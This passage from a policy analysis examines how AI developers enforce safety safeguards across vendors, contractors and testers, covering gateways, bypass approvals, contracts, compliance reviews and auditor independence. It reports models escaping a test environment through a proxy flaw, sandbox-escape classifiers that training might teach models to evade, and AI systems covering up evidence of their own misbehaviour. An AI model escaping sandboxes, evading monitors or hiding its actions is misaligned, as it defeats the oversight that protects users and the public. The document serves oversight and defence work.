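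The last row of the table is a weaker comparison because covered bodies write to patients, while contractors write to the covered body. Only nine contractors had sent any notices. These most often left out the names of the people affected and the steps those people should take to protect themselves, which the covered body needs before it can warn them.

These audits graded documents rather than practice, as does the scoring of AI developers' safety frameworks. The health department's 2012 audits had included visits, but in 2016 and 2017 it wanted to test a cheaper method. A common error was submitting a risk analysis written for a separate government programme that covered only certified electronic record systems. Such an analysis might be accurate and still miss patient information held elsewhere.

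### Where delegation mattered

These results can't be combined into a single estimate of the effect of delegation. Y-12 was a single intrusion that investigators studied because it succeeded, while GAO compared screeners' scores and the health auditors graded paperwork. Standards for adequate performance also differ between the fields.

The airport and health comparisons suggest that moving work to a contractor need not lower compliance when the contractor has the same detailed rules and the same body checks both groups. But both groups can still perform poorly. Screeners of both kinds failed the covert tests, and more than four in five organisations in each health group had an inadequate risk analysis. An AI developer that found its data vendors as compliant as its own research teams might still have a serious problem with both.

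Delegation seems to have done the most harm where one organisation held information that another needed. Y-12's guards relied on cameras that a different company maintained, and nobody told them when the cameras broke. Hospitals need their contractors to recognise and report breaches. AI developers who rely on a tester's network settings are in a similar position, as are testers who rely on a developer's monitoring. Putting one organisation in charge, as the NNSA did after the break-in, means information has to pass through fewer steps. Where that is impossible, each side needs to know promptly when the other's safeguard stops working.

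Inspections helped only when inspectors could act on what they found. Officials at Y-12 saw the faults every day but believed they had no power to demand repairs, while the TSA can require a screening company to correct its work or can replace the company. Y-12 also set no firm end date for substitute measures, so a camera could stay broken for six months while the paperwork remained in order. A developer that lets a team or vendor work without a classifier could avoid this by giving every exception an end date and setting aside money and staff to restore the safeguard before then.

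A developer could also use the health auditors' design to compare its own teams with its vendors. It would pick some of each at random and have the same people check the same safeguards, using live tests instead of document reviews. With a few dozen in each group, it would detect only large differences between them, but it could fix every fault it found.

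## Audits, contracts and built-in enforcement

A developer can hold its teams, vendors and hosts to a policy by building safeguards into the systems they have to use, writing duties into contracts, or auditing compliance. Built-in safeguards act before anything goes wrong and do not rely on anyone's goodwill, so a developer should use them wherever it can and leave the rest to contracts and audits.

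### Safeguards that come with the model

When a partner runs the model on its own machines, the developer can keep the key to the encrypted weights. Whenever a machine requests the key, the developer can check that the machine is approved, record the request, and refuse it if the partner has broken its promises. Refusing does not remove weights that a machine has already decrypted.

For partners who only query the model, the equivalent is a gateway, a single service that handles every request from customers, contractors, testers and staff. The developer attaches its classifiers and logs to the gateway, so they cover a new vendor from the first day without the vendor installing anything. This works only if the machines running the model reject requests from anywhere else. Otherwise, engineers will eventually build another route, like the separate path that Anthropic's contractors used.

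Defaults determine what happens when someone forgets a step. If engineers have to switch a classifier on for each new channel and forget one time in twenty, a developer that opens twenty channels a year will leave about one of them unprotected. If the classifier is on by default, forgetting to switch it off leaves a channel that blocks some legitimate work. Users will complain about an unnecessary block within days, but hardly anyone complains about a missing one. The same reasoning supports blocking all outgoing traffic by default, since a researcher who needs a website will ask for access.

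The developer also has to decide what the gateway does if the classifier crashes. The gateway can block all traffic, which interrupts customers, or let requests through unchecked until engineers fix the classifier. Commercial pressure favours letting paying customers' requests through. Contractors and testers can usually wait an hour, so blocking their requests is the better rule.

Developers can also set spending limits on access keys. The thief who stole a key from METR used about $600,000 worth of a developer's models in three weeks, or roughly $28,600 a day. At that average rate, a cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped the key in under an hour. METR would have had to ask for a higher cap before each large evaluation, which is a small nuisance, but the developer would then have known when to expect heavy use.

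### Anthropic's controls on its own staff and models

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists four kinds of control that can stop an action before it happens: security around the weights, sandboxes for training and evaluation, review of code changes, and sandboxes and blocking classifiers for internal use of the models. Staff must run their most autonomous agents either in a sandbox or under a classifier, and an automated reviewer examines changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

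After the July incidents, Anthropic added a classifier to its internal evaluations that checks whether a model is probing or escaping its environment, or gaining unexpected internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify this classifier before using it in training. If a model loses reward whenever the classifier catches it, training may favour versions that escape undetected. Built-in enforcement against people has less of this problem, because a contractor does not attempt the same task thousands of times and learn from each result.

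Anthropic has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. Outsiders have also tested some of the controls. METR's *Updates* record that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Such exercises are meant to find flaws, so finding some is not scandalous, but the results show that one or two people can find holes within a few weeks in controls that the developer's own staff designed and tested.

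### When a team has an approved bypass

Some teams have to work without a safeguard, so every default safeguard needs an off switch. Teams ask to use it more often when there are more false alarms. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces in full a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's biological classifiers block enough harmless work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own laxer rules. Anthropic's own biologists presumably find the classifiers just as annoying.

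The eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms came from an off switch of this kind, which the software also applied to outsiders. The models that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July also went through an approved opening, a proxy that fetched software packages for them. The environment was otherwise isolated, and SC Media reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in the proxy. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, which touched accounts on four outside services.

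Bypasses also accumulate. The average number in force is the number a developer approves each month times the average number of months each one lasts. A developer that approves ten a month has about ten in force if they expire after a month, but 180 if they stay until someone removes them and that takes eighteen months on average. A committee that reviews only new requests would not see this difference.

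A bypass does less harm if it is limited to a named person and a particular project, expires automatically, and turns off only the blocking. Logging should continue, because a researcher who needs uncensored answers to dangerous questions rarely needs them to go unrecorded. Someone other than the research lead whose experiment needs the bypass should approve it. Anthropic's planned controls against accidental use of less protected agents would not stop a lead who had the authority to grant exemptions.

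### What contracts can add

A developer cannot install its own software in a data vendor's office or a cloud company's building, so it needs promises about what happens there. The simplest is a promise to report incidents quickly. US defence suppliers have to report them within 72 hours, and a developer could demand the same. AISI's incident involved an OpenAI model as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI told OpenAI six days after discovering it, which would have broken such a rule. Irregular, which told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, would have complied. But the 72 hours start only when the partner discovers the incident. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January and nobody noticed it until August, so a strict reporting deadline would not have led to earlier discovery. The contract also has to require the partner to look for problems, for example by checking for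 outside connections before each run.

Flow-down clauses require a vendor to put the developer's terms into its own subcontracts, which can delay notice of a breach. For example, a data company might hire a recruiter that uses a login service. If each firm has 72 hours to notify the next one up the chain, the developer may learn of a breach nine days after the login service does. Requiring every firm to notify the developer directly removes this delay. The vendor should also have to name its subcontractors so the developer can check them.

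A right to inspect is worth little if the developer never uses it, and full inspections are expensive and easy to postpone. The right to run a cheaper check may be more useful, such as sending a test request from an ordinary contractor's account at any time, without warning. Cloud companies are unlikely to admit every customer to their data centres. They usually offer reports from auditors they have hired themselves, and the developer relies on those instead.

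Contracts should also specify how long a partner keeps its records. Anthropic found the January incident in August, by which time a vendor that deleted logs after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence. The contractor gap lasted eleven months, so a year is a sensible minimum. Partners should store the records where the model under test cannot reach them. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record the systems' activity as critical to security.

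### The right to learn that an old test was faulty

The incidents at Irregular prompted SC Media's columnist to propose terms for testing contracts. The tester would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, the network access it actually had, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether other customers shared the system. The tester would have to tell a customer about any serious fault it later found in an environment that the customer's runs had used, even if the fault came to light during someone else's test. The customer could then ask which of its past runs the fault affected and get a direct answer.

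With these records, Anthropic could have asked Irregular for a list of the runs that had internet access and avoided much of its search through 481 million transcripts.

That depends on how Irregular had filled in the record. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environment was sealed, so a record copied from the design would have listed the dangerous runs as safe. The column is for the "effective" policy, and a developer should insist on that word. To check the policy, a program would try to open an outside web page at the start of each run and save the result. The right to an answer about past runs is also no use if the tester's engineers have since changed the environment without noting which runs used which version.

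The usual penalty for breaking a contract is losing the business. That is too severe for a missing log entry, and a developer that needs a test finished this week will not impose it. Smaller penalties are more credible, such as refusing to pay for any run that arrives without its record.

### How a compliance review could work

Someone still has to check whether people keep these promises and whether the built-in safeguards run. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how an outsider could do this for a developer that has published a safety framework. It covers six questions and suggests three levels of ambition for each. The Big Four in the table are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

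| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in the field |
| What evidence do they see? | How the company says it governs itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also how procedures run in practice, and technical systems |
| What do they check against? | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
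| What becomes public? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay to any plans | Some plans wait until a few key areas comply | Some plans wait until key areas comply |
| How often? | Occasionally | Every year | Every year |

The evidence available to a reviewer matters most when checking whether safeguards run everywhere. A minimalist reviewer would have read Anthropic's policy and organisation chart and learned nothing about the contractor platforms. Staff interviews might not have helped either, because the people in charge did not know that safeguards were missing there. Only a reviewer with technical access could have found the gap, by sending a test request.

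A list of controls lets a reviewer test a general promise. To test "We apply our classifiers to all relevant models," the reviewer would list every route to the model, send a prohibited request along each one, and confirm that the classifier blocked it and that the log recorded it. A reviewer who works from the policy's own wording has to ask the company whether it applies its classifiers to all relevant models, and in 2025 Anthropic would honestly have answered yes.

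Yearly reviews are much more likely to find long-lasting gaps than short ones. A gap that opens at a random time and lasts eleven months has a 92 per cent chance of being open on the day of the review, compared with about 3 per cent for a gap of ten days. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews that follow an event. For safeguards that depend on delegates, good triggers would be a new vendor, a new model, or a change in the software that handles requests.

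Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance partly by changing how staff behave. They cite research showing that employees tend to do better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. Even preparing for a review can help, as when Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing for one, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

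The costs of a review include fees, managers' time and lawyers who decide what the reviewer may see. Some of these costs are no lower for small developers, so they weigh more on them. A review can also be wrong and leave everyone with a false sense of security. Staff may say less if they fear their manager will read their comments.

Reviewers could also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though that count covers suppliers of every kind. METR's two incidents in 2026 are more relevant. As other sensitive industries do, a company can vet reviewers as it vets its own staff, split duties so that no reviewer sees everything, log the files they open, and have them read the most secret documents in a supervised room. Homewood and colleagues think the security benefits may outweigh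 the risks, since banks and cloud companies already let private firms review their security.

### Who pays the auditor

The usefulness of an audit depends largely on whether auditors report what they find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required the plants to have yearly pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

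The researchers left some plants under the old system and randomly moved others to a new one, which assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers re-tested a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

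The changes were made together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money and how much from the re-testing. A developer would be wise to copy both. The measurements were also simple, since a chimney's emissions are either over the limit or not. Auditors judging whether a safety argument is convincing have far more room for honest disagreement, which also makes dishonest judgments harder to detect.

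Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions, such as hours, wages and safety, at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when everyone on the team was a man.

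These auditors were not randomly assigned, so differences between the factories may explain part of the result. For example, a factory that pays for its own audit may be better run. Repeat visits are also hard to interpret, since a factory may have fixed the faults found last time. But the payment result matches the one from Gujarat, where plants were randomly assigned.

The developer buys the vendor's services, so it should choose and pay the vendor's auditor, change auditors from time to time, and re-test some of the results itself. This remedy is harder to apply when the developer itself is audited, because there is no obvious buyer to pay the auditor instead.

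### Who reviews the developers

In September Anthropic announced that it would help fund evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they should be able to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to identify blind spots. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic also says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would resemble the Gujarat design only if the pool also chose the evaluator.

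METR takes no payment for its work and relies on donations, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports that developers give METR access and free use of their models. METR uses these models for both research and evaluations, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could withdraw the access and the free use. The Gujarat reform removed that power too, because a plant could not refuse the auditor it was randomly assigned.

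Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had endorsed independent publication in September. Reuters had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Another idea under discussion was to have the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators at work, which would probably make staff less frank with the evaluators.

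### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. The limit on privileged information may matter for a compliance review, because companies often have their lawyers run internal investigations.

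METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report around this time, both under older agreements. The table compares the terms.

| | Review of 20 October | Review of 5 November | Employee-level access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Risks from automated research | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| Evidence | Only Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Internal systems, with the exceptions above |
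| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information | Narrow redactions and no veto |
| What METR may disclose about redactions | None were made | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings relied on it | May challenge them publicly |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but changed none of their conclusions. The main weakness is the evidence, because Anthropic's February report left out the contractor platforms, and a reviewer who works only from such a report is unlikely to notice what it omits.

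With more evidence, METR disagreed with Anthropic on one important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", about an accompanying study of how fast the company's research is speeding up, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He argued that the details would have helped competitors to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it means readers have to trust METR, as they would once have had to trust Anthropic.

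Some of METR's practices make this easier. METR (2026) published its original review of the February Risk Report alongside an updated one and told readers to rely on the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge whether the public version hid anything important.

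Six people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and compares them unfavourably with the large resident teams that examine banks. They could still do a lot on a narrow question, such as testing a few dozen routes to a model, which would take a week or two and is a much smaller job than judging whether the model is dangerous. But access to Anthropic's systems does not extend to a cloud company's data centre or a vendor's office, so METR would also need those firms' agreement.

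The outside review that bears most directly on the contractor gap has weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio up after the review, but for this chapter it would have been better to do so beforehand.

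### Deadlines for outside auditors

Voluntary arrangements like these may soon be more common in the United States. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

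The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards they might be expected to check. Companies that choose auditors in a hurry will probably choose firms they already know. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that missed either date would mainly face embarrassment.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Their value will depend on which document auditors hold a developer to. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. In a reply quoted by thezvi, Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right,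 an auditor who checked Anthropic only against that framework could not fault the company for failing to apply a safeguard to a research team's work.

### RAND's options for regulating developers

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares four ways to make developers meet common security standards. It draws on expert interviews and on seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements.

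| Approach | Who runs it | How it checks | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new federal institute, under a new law | Inspections, audits, government attacks on the systems, protection for whistleblowers | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | The federal government, as a customer | Regular scans, periodic outside audits | Medium | Medium | Medium |
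| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Regular scans, periodic outside audits, a public register | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common checks | Low | Low | Light |

Mitch and colleagues argue that the choice of approach should depend on how dangerous decision-makers expect AI to become and how much they trust market forces. They also found that companies' security measures had more frequent gaps under regimes with weak verification or enforcement.

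The accord as it stands is closest to self-regulation, with outside auditors added. Its weakness is that only the company can run unannounced checks for faults. Of the four options, only government standards include independent attacks on a developer's systems and protection for people who report problems. The defence record suggests that this protection may be as useful as the attacks, since MORSECORP's own head of security exposed its false score. All three of RAND's formal regimes put the duties on the developer, so an inspector would still reach a data vendor or testing firm mainly through its contract with the developer.
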